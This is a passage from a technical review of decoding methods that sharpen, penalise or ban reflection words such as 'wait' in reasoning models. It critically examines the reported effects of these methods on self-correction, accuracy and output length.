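Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, also intervene only at uncertain positions, but they change which tokens the decoder favours there. Their Minimal Test-Time Intervention (MTI) works as follows:

1. The decoder computes the entropy of the next token. If it is at or below a threshold, decoding continues as normal.
2. Otherwise, the decoder temporarily adds the words "OUTPUT ERROR" to the text, and the model computes a second set of probabilities.
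3. The decoder combines the two sets so as to move away from the second one, then removes the added words and picks a token.

If P is the usual probability of a token and Q its probability after "OUTPUT ERROR", the combined score is

log P̂ = ω log P + (1 − ω) log Q

with ω = 1.5, so each token's weight is P^1.5 / Q^0.5 before rescaling. If Q were the same for every token, this would be ordinary sharpening at a temperature of 0.67. Since Q varies, MTI can also change which token comes first.

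MTI's effect on "Wait" depends on how the added words change its probability. In the earlier example, "So" has probability 0.50, "Wait" 0.30 and "Perhaps" 0.20. If adding "OUTPUT ERROR" changes these to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, MTI raises "Wait" from 0.30 to 0.45 and makes it the most likely token. The entropy stays at 1.03 nats, so MTI doesn't always reduce the uncertainty it responds to. But mentioning an error might instead make "Wait" more likely. If the added words change the probabilities to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, MTI lowers "Wait" from 0.30 to 0.18.

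With greedy decoding and a threshold of 0.5 nats, MTI raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on general, coding and science benchmarks from 61.70% to 70.98%. It intervened on 21.8% of tokens. The gain was 3 points for Qwen3-14B and about 1 point for Qwen3-32B at its best threshold. A large part of the DeepSeek gain came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the score rose from 29.29% to 51.52%. Yang and colleagues attribute the low starting score to highly repetitive output under greedy decoding, so MTI may have helped partly by breaking loops. This would fit their finding that even an irrelevant added word such as "apple" improved on plain decoding, though by less.

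The sampling results are a fairer test. Over eight runs of AIME 2024 at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, the DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 54.17% to 62.92% with a threshold of 1 nat, but fell to 51.67% with a threshold of 0.5. Qwen3-8B did best with a threshold of 1.5, which raised its accuracy from 73.75% to 78.34%. Choosing the best of five thresholds on the test problems makes the gains look larger than they would be on new ones. But MTI beat the baseline at most thresholds, so it probably has some real benefit.

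Yang and colleagues come closest to examining words of doubt. They made word clouds of Qwen3-8B's high-entropy tokens on GPQA-Diamond, with and without MTI. With MTI, "however", "perhaps", "alternatively" and "wait" became more prominent, and "so" became less prominent. Simple sharpening would instead make minority words rarer. But word clouds don't give counts, and these covered only questions that the model got wrong without MTI and right with it, where one would expect a change of course. They don't show whether MTI also added doubt to answers that were already correct, or removed it from answers that stayed wrong.

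### Selecting whole steps by certainty

In March 2026, Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, applied the same idea to whole reasoning steps. The model writes 2, 4 or 8 candidates for its next step, each usually ending at a blank line. The decoder scores them, keeps the one with the highest score, adds it to the text and repeats the process for up to 40 steps. The score, self-certainty, measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform:

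C = −(1/V) Σⱼ log(V pⱼ)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The decoder averages C over all tokens in the candidate. If every token were equally likely, C would be zero. For a vocabulary of just "So", "Wait" and "Perhaps" with the probabilities used above, it is 0.07, and it rises to 0.27 at T = 0.5.

This rule doesn't directly penalize a step for opening with "Wait". All candidates follow the same text, so the model computes the same probabilities for their first token, whichever word it then writes. Candidates' scores differ because of their later tokens and their length, which affects the average. The rule could select a recheck that leads straight into a routine calculation, but it would probably reject one that continues with "maybe I should try something else", because the next tokens are harder to predict.

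Legrand and colleagues tested five small instruction-following models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. On MATH-500, the method consistently beat greedy decoding, and two candidates per step were enough for an improvement. In several cases, it matched or beat a majority vote over a similar number of full answers. On 100 school-level problems translated into Danish, it raised one model's accuracy to as much as four times the greedy score.

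On 100 MATH-500 problems, with 16 candidates per step, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did best when selection stopped after the first few steps. Selecting at every step reduced its accuracy, which Legrand and colleagues interpret as over-optimization. Late selection may have done this by filtering out corrections, but this is a guess because they report no count of words of doubt.

### Separate temperatures for uncertain positions

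Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of sharpening at uncertain positions. They measured entropy on Qwen3-8B and found that the top 20% of positions were above 0.672 nats. They then used one temperature for positions above this threshold and another for those below it, and measured average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025. In one series of runs they varied the temperature at the uncertain positions and held the other at 1, and in the other series they did the reverse.

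Lowering the temperature did more harm at uncertain positions than at others. Raising it at uncertain positions gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could make the output nonsensical. In the three-word example, a temperature of 2 would increase the combined probability of "Wait" and "Perhaps" from 0.50 to 0.58. Elsewhere, the same temperature makes implausible tokens more likely in the middle of a word or formula.

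The gains from EM-INF and MTI, which also act at uncertain positions, were measured against different baselines, which may explain why they seem to conflict with this result. Wang and colleagues started from T = 1, where the model samples freely, while EM-INF started from T = 0.1 and the main MTI results from greedy decoding. MTI can also change which token ranks first, which a lower temperature never does. The results are compatible if long reasoning traces need some variety at these positions and the words MTI adds help restore it.

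The experiment shows that sharpening at uncertain positions hurts this model's performance on competition mathematics. It doesn't show whether losing words of doubt is the cause, because sharpening at those positions also affects "thus", "since" and many ordinary choices of wording, and Wang and colleagues did not track which words disappeared.

### Why lower entropy is no evidence of a better answer

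A decoder that measures entropy and then lowers it will almost always record a success, because entropy falls whether or not the answer improves. In the three-word example, suppose the previous step was sound and only "So" leads to the right answer. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 66%. If the step instead contained a mistake and only "Wait" leads to the right answer, the same change lowers that chance from 30% to 24%. Entropy drops from 1.03 to 0.85 nats in both cases, because the new entropy depends only on the old probabilities and the temperature, not on which continuation is correct.

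Entropy can be a useful proxy for error before an intervention lowers it. Yang and colleagues found higher entropy in wrong answers than in right ones on AIME 2024, although they summed it over the whole response, which automatically gives longer responses higher scores. The intervention weakens the link between entropy and error. If EM-INF reaches its floor, positions that started at 0.7 and 2 nats end up with the same entropy, and a monitor that uses the adjusted probabilities can't tell them apart. Using the original logits avoids this problem at the current position, but later logits still depend on text that the intervention helped to choose.

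Agarwal and colleagues assume that a capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident. Where that is true, sharpening should help on average, and their accuracy results suggest that it sometimes does. This evidence comes from scoring answers against a key, not from the drop in entropy. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to lower its entropy on predicting an individual's values, accuracy stayed at about 66%.

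Other training experiments suggest that entropy is a poor target on its own. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that reducing entropy beyond a certain point may harm reasoning. In *Explore Briefly, Then Decide*, Bin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen3-4B for low average entropy only when its answer was correct. When they removed this condition, accuracy on GSM8K's school-level problems fell from 94.09% to 91.89%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 61.11% to 62.22%, so the condition may not always help. The condition also requires a known correct answer, which is available in training but not when decoding a response to a new question.

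Loops are the clearest case of low entropy without a good answer. Pipis and colleagues note that as a model repeats a passage, its confidence in continuing the repetition grows. A controller that measured only entropy would register falling uncertainty while the model wrote the same sentence until it ran out of tokens.

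## Decoding methods that ban or penalise reflection words

Sharpening can't remove "Wait" from positions where it is already the most likely next token. Researchers who want shorter reasoning traces have therefore changed the logits of specific words directly. The simplest method bans a list of words everywhere. Three other methods try to remove only unnecessary rechecks, but each relies on an indirect sign to identify them.

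### How NoWait works

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, tested a blanket ban called NoWait. It has three steps:

1. They ran QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, 32 times on the AIME 2025 problems, split the traces at blank lines and drew up a list of frequent words.
2. For each model they wanted to test, they searched the vocabulary for every token that contains a listed word, which also finds variants such as "WAIT". They removed unsuitable matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".
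3. While the model writes, the decoder bans these tokens by setting their logits to a large negative value.

The paper puts the number of words at 15, but its printed list has 17. Grouped by function, they are:

| Function | Banned words |
|---|---|
| Open a recheck or a change of course | wait, hmm, alternatively, oh, ah |
| Weaken a claim | maybe |
| Describe checking | check, double-check, verify, again |
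| Introduce a contrast | but, however |
| Refer to alternatives | alternative, another, other |
| General use | now, any |

These can't simply be the most frequent words in the traces, because "the" and "so" are missing, but the paper doesn't explain how the list was narrowed. The list includes "any" and "now", which rarely express doubt, and "but", which is needed for many kinds of contrast, yet it omits "perhaps" and "might".

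The search for matching tokens widens the ban further because it can match a banned word inside a longer one, such as "any" in "many", "now" in "unknown" and "but" in "distribution". How many of these longer words were banned depends on the manual filtering, for which "Ohio" is the only published example.

### What the ban lets through

Qwen3-32B still checked its work under the ban. On a problem from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which are easier than the AIME, it found the answer 36, wrote "Hold on" and confirmed that its values satisfied both equations. It then wrote "BUT hold on" and looked for a missing case. It also solved the problem a second time, under the words "ALTERNATIVE APPROACH".

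The same trace contains "checking" and "but anyway". Either the final list omitted some matching tokens, or the model built the words from smaller pieces, such as "B" and "UT", which contain no banned word. QvQ-72B-Preview, a model that handles images and video, got around the ban by using Chinese words for "any" and "another" and a Spanish word for "other" in the middle of English sentences. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) banned 35 markers and also found that models could go on checking without them.

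In another example, the ban removed the reasoning as well as the reflection words. QvQ had to say how a pendulum's energy changes after a woman in a video adds something to her experiment. Without the ban, it wrote 2,119 tokens, considered what she might have added, went through the five options, noted that it was "not entirely sure" about one possibility, and chose option D. With the ban, it described the video in 445 tokens and chose D without arguing for it. The shorter trace, which Wang, Feng and colleagues present as more straightforward, gives a reader no reason to believe the answer and no sign that the question was ambiguous.

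### Does the ban cover the final answer?

NoWait bans words during generation, and the paper mentions no point at which the ban ends. If the ban continues after the reasoning trace, it also restricts the answer the user sees. The model then can't easily write "However, I could not verify this figure, so check it again", which contains four banned words, though it could still write "I was unable to confirm this figure".

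The experiments don't show how often this happens, because Wang, Feng and colleagues took each answer from the reasoning trace and scored only whether it was correct. Anyone running an open-weight model could lift the ban at the marker that ends the trace, which would protect caveats in the final answer but not rechecks in the trace.

### Results for accuracy and length

The effect on accuracy varied widely between models:

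| Model | Test | Accuracy without the ban | Accuracy with the ban | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.67% | 68.00% | −31% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.67% | 64.44% | −14% |
| Qwen3-14B, distilled | AIME 2025 | 78.00% | 61.33% | −18% |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled | AIME 2025 | 74.61% | 60.00% | −15% |
| Qwen3-4B, distilled | AIME 2025 | 70.00% | 56.67% | −32% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | EMMA-mini | 34.75% | 27.50% | −60% |

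The AIME has 30 problems and the researchers ran each benchmark five times, so QwQ-32B's gain is two more correct answers out of 150, which could easily be chance. The model also gained 4.25 points on AMC 2023 but lost 2 points on AIME 2024. Overall, there is no clear sign that the ban made it better or worse at mathematics, though it did make the traces much shorter.

Kimi-VL, a smaller model for images and text, lost more on EMMA-mini, which tests reasoning that combines pictures and text in mathematics, physics, chemistry and coding. On three other image benchmarks, the ban lowered its scores by about 2 points each and shortened its output by 40 to 51%.

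The largest losses were in distilled models, which learn by imitating the reasoning traces of a stronger model. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model's reasoning depend on the structure of the traces it copied. They think removing the reflection words breaks this structure, so the model can't check its work properly and gives up on lines of reasoning too early, especially on hard problems. They contrast these models with Qwen3-32B, which they describe as trained with reinforcement learning.

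The losses grew with difficulty. On AMC 2023, the accuracy of the three distilled Qwen3 models changed by −3 to +1.75 points. They lost about 5 points each on AIME 2024 and 13 to 17 on AIME 2025. Two other distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B, lost about 9 and 11 points on AIME 2025. All five lost accuracy on both AIME tests, so the harm is probably real for models like these.

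It is less certain that training method explains the difference. Qwen3-32B is also the largest of the four Qwen3 models, so size could account for it. Oddly, all three smaller models beat the 32B model on AIME 2025 before the ban, and unusually high starting scores would exaggerate the fall. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B lost 6.1 points, more than the 14B model (4.8) or the 8B model (5.4), so the contrast between training methods doesn't hold there. In the same results, the 4B model rose from 53.54% to 76.26% under the ban, above every other Qwen3 model, which looks like an error.

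The pattern may also arise because a ban interferes more often on hard problems. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Thinking, as well as distilled models, use more reflection words on more complex problems. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that NoWait can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy. The results for distilled models support this criticism.

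### One list for many models

NoWait's word list came from one model's answers to mathematics problems, and other models express doubt differently. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to factual errors in what users write, "wait" appeared in over 95% of reasoning traces from Qwen 3.5 models, 17.6% from Mistral 4 Small, 5.9% from Gemma 4 E4B and 2.7% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kou and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B used "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 98.3 times for "but" and 28.1 times for "perhaps". NoWait would ban "but", this model's most common reflection word, and still allow "perhaps", its second most common.

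So the same list could have little effect on one model and be very disruptive for another. If a new model loses only a little accuracy, it might not need to recheck its work, or it might recheck in words that aren't on the list.

### Penalizing early changes of approach

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) describes a milder intervention with a different aim. Its authors argue that reasoning models suffer from "underthinking", dropping promising approaches before working them out. Their thought switching penalty, TIP, discourages words such as "alternatively" at the start of each new approach:

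new logit = old logit − α, during the first β tokens of the approach

TIP uses α = 3 and β = 600. Subtracting 3 from a logit divides the token's odds by e³, or about 20. This cuts the probability of "Alternatively" from 0.30 to 0.02, but only from 0.97 to 0.62. TIP therefore usually allows a change of course to which the model assigns a very high probability, whereas a ban would block it. The penalty stops 600 tokens into each approach and resumes when the next one begins.

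The case for TIP rests on evidence that models abandon promising approaches. In one example, a model's first approach could have solved the problem, but the model dropped it after 411 tokens, wrote about 7,270 more and ended with a guess. Over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one approach that two distilled DeepSeek models judged capable of reaching the correct answer.

That figure is probably too high. When the researchers checked the judging procedure on 55 incorrect approaches, it accepted about 18% of them as correct. If a response contained ten incorrect approaches and the procedure's errors were independent, it would accept at least one of them 87% of the time.

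The accuracy results are stronger evidence. Averaged over 32 samples per problem, TIP raised QwQ-32B-Preview's score on AIME 2024 from 38.3% to 44.1%, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's from 61.4% to 64.1% and DeepSeek-R1's from 73.8% to 74.8%. The researchers had tuned the penalty on earlier AIME problems, not the test problems. QwQ-32B-Preview also gained 1.5 points on GPQA-Diamond and 0.6 points on the hardest MATH-500 problems.

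These gains may not have come from fewer changes of approach. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B-Preview gained the most, although its average number of switching words fell only from 16.1 to 13.9. DeepSeek-R1's average fell from 13.8 to 5.7, but the model gained only 1 point.

TIP assumes that an early switch is usually premature. This assumption fails when the first approach is mistaken and the model would otherwise have abandoned it within 600 tokens. The penalty depends only on how long the model has followed an approach, so it discourages leaving a bad one as much as a good one. The gains suggest that persistence helped these models on average, but they don't show how many useful switches the penalty prevented.

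### Removing "wait" when it is unlikely

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to identify "self-affirmation reflections", rechecks that only confirm what the model has already written. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read 500 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, pick out the steps that reflected on earlier work, and decide which merely affirmed it. Its classifications were right 80.6% of the time on 20 problems the researchers labelled by hand.

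The first word of a self-affirming recheck tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other rechecks. At these points, the model might write "Wait, let me double-check" in one sample and continue with the solution in another. This led to a rule that sets the probability of "Wait" or "wait" to zero when it is below a threshold.

At a threshold of 0.5, the decoder would remove a "Wait" with a probability of 0.40, even if it was the most likely token, but keep one with a probability of 0.97. The rule therefore keeps the reflection words that the model is most likely to produce, which NoWait always blocks.

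Liu and colleagues tested the decoder on five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They report that it cut average length by 8.4 to 18.7% with little change in average accuracy over four mathematics tests. These savings came at thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9, where the decoder also removes many instances of "wait" that were likely under the model. At 0.3, the savings were under 7% for every model, so most of the reported savings depended on removing more than the unlikely instances.

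The averages also obscure a loss of accuracy on hard problems. At a threshold of 0.9, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 1.6 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. Any one of these drops could be chance, as there were only eight samples for each of 30 problems, but all five models got worse. Adding "alternatively" and "but" to the rule at this threshold shortened the 1.5B model's output by 44% on average, and its AIME score fell from 31.7% to 24.6%.

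The rule is based on the assumption that low-probability doubts are useless. Liu and colleagues found that useful and useless rechecks differed in probability, but the two ranges overlapped, so any threshold removes some useful rechecks. They argue that the model can still start a necessary recheck with another word, such as "double-check".

An experiment by Kou and colleagues helps test the assumption. They gave OLMo-3 models partial solutions, some correct and some with one inserted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. The base model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the flawed solutions and 19.9% of the correct ones. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. A "wait" that the model is likely to write is therefore better evidence of an error than an unlikely one, which supports the rule.

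However, an average of 47.1% over two sentences is consistent with a low probability at each one. If "Wait" could appear only at the start of each sentence, with the same probability both times, that probability would be about 27%. A threshold of 0.3 would then remove the word at both places, even though the solution contained an error. The real probabilities would vary from problem to problem, so the rule would remove some of these warranted rechecks and keep others.

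The rule can also make the opposite error and allow rechecks that it should block. Liu and colleagues observed loops in which a model repeatedly confirmed a correct answer, and the probability of the word that opened each recheck kept rising. Once that probability passes the threshold, the decoder allows the word every time, even though these rechecks are the least useful. The rule can stop such a loop only while the probability is still below the threshold.

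For comparison, they applied TIP's penalty to "wait" alone. With the recommended settings, average accuracy changed by at most 1 point for any model, and length hardly fell. When they kept the penalty on for the 1.5B model's whole trace, length dropped by 22% and accuracy by 1 point. This suggests that TIP saves few tokens because its penalty is time-limited, although the test is indirect because TIP targets changes of approach.

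### Blocking rechecks when the model seems certain

Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression (CGRS), from Huang, Lin and colleagues, in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, estimates whether the model already has an answer it is sure of. It works as follows:

1. At each blank line in the output, the decoder makes a side copy of the text and adds a prompt for the final answer. The model writes a tentative answer there, and the main text stays unchanged.
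2. The decoder computes a certainty score C from the average token entropy H of the tentative answer and the vocabulary size V: C = 1 − H / log V.
3. It turns the score into a blocking probability: p = max(0, (C − 0.9) / 0.1).
4. Until the next blank line, it blocks "Wait", "But", "Alternatively", "Hmm" and their variants at each token with probability p.

At a score of 0.9 or below, the decoder blocks nothing. At a score of 1, it blocks these words every time.

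A threshold of 0.9 sounds strict, but it isn't. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size Qwen models use, log V is 11.9 nats. This is the maximum possible entropy, and real hesitation between a few answers looks tiny beside it. Some invented cases show the effect:

| Tentative answer | Average entropy | Score | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, evenly split between three options | 1.10 nats | 0.908 | 8% |
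| One token, evenly split between two options | 0.69 nats | 0.942 | 42% |
| Three tokens, only the first evenly split between two options | 0.23 nats | 0.981 | 81% |
| Every token certain, answer right | 0 nats | 1 | 100% |
| Every token certain, answer wrong | 0 nats | 1 | 100% |

In the third case, the model is evenly split between two answers, but averaging hides this because the remaining tokens are determined by the first. The decoder would still block a "Wait" four times out of five. Huang and colleagues' example of high certainty, from a MATH-500 problem, has a score of 0.926, which at this vocabulary size corresponds to an even choice between about 2.4 tokens.

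Even so, the score seems to be useful. The best evidence is a comparison on AMC 2023 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in which Huang and colleagues blocked the same words with different fixed probabilities:

| Chance of blocking | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 5,861 |
| 25% | 81.7% | 3,729 |
| 50% | 80.0% | 3,266 |
| 100% | 76.7% | 2,373 |
| Set by CGRS | 88.3% | 3,406 |

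CGRS and the fixed 50% rule produced responses of similar length, but CGRS was 8.3 points more accurate. This suggests that accuracy depends on when the decoder blocks the words, not just how often. But the test has only 40 problems, each run three times, so the gap is ten correct answers out of 120. The researchers had also used this model's traces on the same problems to select the banned tokens.

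NoWait reports a much smaller effect for the same model and test. Its permanent ban on a longer list of words reduced accuracy from 73% to 72% and length by 10%, whereas Huang and colleagues' permanent ban reduced accuracy by 10.8 points and length by 60%. The unmodified model also scored 14.5 points lower in the NoWait experiment, so differences in prompts or settings must have mattered a great deal. A single benchmark result therefore can't establish how much banning these words reduces accuracy.

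Across seven models and four benchmarks, CGRS shortened output by an average of 18.5% to 41.9%, depending on the model, while average accuracy changed by at most 3 points in either direction. The worst single result came from Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, where accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.0%, but the three smaller Qwen3 models gained 1 to 2 points on the same questions.

CGRS may also affect the final answer. Huang and colleagues point out that it doesn't depend on the marker that ends the reasoning trace, which helps with QwQ-32B because that model often keeps rechecking after the marker. This also means that CGRS can block a caveat that starts with "But", most likely when the model seems certain.

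### Confident errors

CGRS assumes that a model has little need to check an answer it is certain of. Skipping the check saves tokens when the answer is right, but if the model is certain of a wrong answer, the decoder suppresses the recheck and the model's uncertainty won't reveal the error.

Suppose a model produces 100 tentative answers. It is certain about 80, of which 8 are wrong, and uncertain about 20, of which 10 are wrong. A rule that blocks rechecks only for the certain answers avoids 72 unnecessary rechecks. But it also blocks rechecks of 8 of the 18 wrong answers, almost half, even though 90% of the certain answers are correct.

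*Oops, Wait* (2026) divides uses of "wait" by whether they come before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. Before the jump, the word usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning. Afterwards, it usually introduces a double-check or a summary. CGRS mainly removes the later uses, which are often redundant. But if the jump was to a wrong answer, removing a double-check may remove the model's last chance to correct it.

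CGRS also doesn't account for the probability the model assigns to reflection words. A model might give "Wait" a probability of 0.97 because its reasoning has just produced a contradiction, yet still give the old result with high confidence when prompted for a tentative answer. CGRS would probably block "Wait" in this case, while Liu and colleagues' rule would not.

Overall accuracy can't show how often this happens. Rechecking sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so blocking it can preserve some right answers and leave some wrong ones uncorrected without changing the total. To measure how often blocking prevents a correction, researchers would have to take the cases in which the model was certain of a wrong tentative answer, continue each one with and without the block, and compare the number of corrections. Huang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, length and the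 number of reflection words, so the number of confident errors that CGRS leaves uncorrected is unknown.

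## What happens to self-correction and accuracy

Blocking words that express doubt can lower accuracy by preventing a correction, or raise it by keeping a model from abandoning a right answer. Experiments have found both effects. The drops in accuracy tend to be largest for distilled models on hard mathematics problems. In other cases they are often small, partly because many rechecks are unnecessary and partly because models can recheck without using the blocked words.

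### Corrections with no visible cause

Kim and colleagues call a correction reactive when it follows a visible sign of error, such as a calculation that gives a negative length. In a proactive correction, the model has no such sign but writes "Wait, is that correct?" about a step that looked sound, goes back and finds a mistake. A word ban probably does less harm to reactive corrections, because the contradiction stays in the text whatever the next word is.

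To count both kinds, they collected responses to 600 problems from the AIME, the AMC and MATH-500. GPT-5 then picked out the responses in which a model started down a wrong path, corrected itself and reached the right answer. Six ordinary Qwen models did this in under 1% of their responses, mostly after a visible error. Four reasoning models each did so 622 to 755 times, and 22 to 35% of these corrections were proactive.

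Successful proactive corrections occurred in 2.9 to 5.3% of each reasoning model's responses, assuming each model wrote eight responses per problem, as the ordinary models did. A ban that stopped every proactive correction and no reactive ones could therefore lower these models' accuracy on this set by at most roughly 2.9 to 5.3 percentage points. Five in six of the problems come from MATH-500, and these models can solve most of those, so the percentage is probably higher on the AIME problems alone.

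### Adding doubt to an answer

Kim and colleagues also tested whether inserting an expression of doubt helps. They took failed attempts by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, cut each one off at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length, and had the model continue from there. In some runs they first added a sentence such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", which doesn't say where the mistake is. With this sentence added, about 15% of the failed attempts ended in the right answer.

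Some attempts recovered without the added sentence, since a cut at 20% may come before the mistake. After a cut at 90%, this hardly ever happened, but adding the sentence of doubt still led some attempts to the right answer, so its effect wasn't just from allowing another try. However, the experiment didn't compare it with a neutral sentence. It also used only failed attempts, so it couldn't measure how many right answers the same doubt would have made wrong.

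In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) counted changes in both directions. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with reinforcement learning and collected 320,000 answers to MATH-500 problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B at various stages of training. Then they asked the model again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

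The second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones, about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because the model started with more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If a model that was right 90% of the time had the same two rates, its accuracy would fall to about 72%. A stronger model would probably keep more of its right answers, but forcing it to doubt them would help less because it would have fewer errors to fix. On cryptic crosswords, where the model was right only about 10% of the time, 5,380 answers improved and 5,004 got worse. Some of these changes would have happened without the cue, because a model that samples its tokens can give a different answer each time.

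### Taking doubt away

Kim and colleagues ran the opposite test, removing doubt from models that rely on it. They effectively banned nine words ("wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might" and "check") by lowering their logits by 100. The performance of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 32B dropped by around 10%. The models sometimes used other phrases instead, so this may understate the effect of removing doubt altogether.

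To prevent that, they told each model to proceed "without expressing uncertainty or doubt", kept its traces for 800 problems it answered correctly, and fine-tuned it on those traces to remove the habit. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems.

| Model | Before | After | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 4 → 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 5 → 1 |
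| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 5 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15 → 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 24 → 13 |

Decoding settings may explain much of the drop from 80.0% to 43.3%. The 80.0% is the 32B model's best result across several settings, reached at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. With greedy decoding, the same model scored 50.0%. Kim and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding for single-attempt scores. If they also used it for the fine-tuned model, the fair comparison is between 50.0% and 43.3%, a difference of two problems.

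The first three rows are also a reason for caution, because all three models got worse even though they hardly ever corrected themselves before the fine-tuning and so expressed little doubt for it to remove. Either this is chance, which is quite possible with so few problems, or the fine-tuning did harm in some other way. For example, traces that succeed without any expressed doubt are probably shorter and come from easier problems. Fine-tuning the same models on 800 of their ordinary traces would have separated these effects.

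Training in the other direction gave mixed results. Fine-tuning on 800 traces from strong reasoning models, averaging 77 uses of "wait" each, multiplied the AIME 2024 scores of the same three base models by up to 2.6. Other models with similar starting scores, for which words such as "wait" had been very improbable before the training, got substantially worse. Learning to write these words is evidently not enough to improve accuracy, and the gains may come as much from the worked solutions in the traces as from the expressions of doubt.

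### The convergence proposition

Kim and colleagues support their experiments with a proof. Let Hₜ be the model's uncertainty about the final answer after t steps, measured as entropy, and let η be a level low enough to count as settled. The proof assumes that:

1. Whenever Hₜ is above η, each expression of doubt lowers it by at least δ.
2. At every such step, the model expresses doubt with a probability of at least ρ.

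The expected number of steps until the uncertainty falls to η is then at most

(E[H₀] − η) / (ρδ)

The uncertainty falls by at least ρδ per step on average and has to fall by H₀ − η in total, so the bound is (H₀ − η)/(ρδ) steps. With four equally likely answers, H₀ is 1.39 nats. If the model expresses doubt at one step in 100 (ρ = 0.01), each doubt removes 0.05 nats (δ = 0.05) and η is 0.1, the bound is about 2,570 steps. If suitable values of ρ and δ exist for every η, the expected uncertainty goes to zero, even if no visible error appears.

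The proof follows from its assumptions, but the first assumption is implausible. It requires every doubt to reduce uncertainty before any recheck has taken place, whereas a useful doubt often increases it. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 99% and the right one 1%, the entropy is 0.06 nats. A doubt that changes these probabilities to 60% and 40% is an improvement, but it raises the entropy to 0.67 nats. Kim and colleagues point out that conditioning on extra information can't increase entropy, but this holds only on average over everything the model might have written, and a particular sentence can still increase it. The proof also assumes that no other step increases uncertainty, which rules out steps that make the problem look harder.

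Even if the uncertainty reaches zero, the answer may be wrong, as with the model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital. The proposition therefore shows only convergence to an answer, though the paper describes it as convergence towards the correct one. It also doesn't cover confident errors, because their uncertainty starts below η.

The argument that doubt is necessary also depends on the claim, questioned earlier, that unwritten doubt can't affect later tokens. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared internal vectors within Qwen2.5-1.5B and within the version trained on R1's output. One group of vectors came from tokens just before "wait", and the other came from identical tokens, such as full stops, with no "wait" in the next 100 tokens. The two groups formed separate clusters in both models.

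They then pushed the models' vectors along the average difference between the groups. Pushing towards reflection improved accuracy by up to 12%, and pushing away from it shortened the output by over 32% without a significant loss of performance. An internal state can thus influence the text before any doubt appears in it. But it largely influenced how much the model reflected in writing, so this is weak evidence that a model can correct itself silently.

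Writing a doubt down may help because it lets every later step use the model's assessment and makes a recheck a natural continuation. It adds no outside evidence about the answer, since the model computes the assessment from the existing text.

### How much reflection is redundant

Jiang and colleagues tested how much of a trace the answer depends on. They took complete traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, divided them into segments at high-entropy points, discarded the last segment and had the model answer from the rest. This saved 26.8% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 92.8% to 92.6%, a difference of one problem in 500. Discarding the last four segments saved 67.4% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, or 43 problems.

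So the end of a trace is mostly dispensable on problems like these, and the middle is less so. A decoder can't apply this directly, because the last segment can't be identified while the model is still writing. The cut could also have prevented some corrections and saved some right answers, with the two effects partly canceling out in the small net loss.

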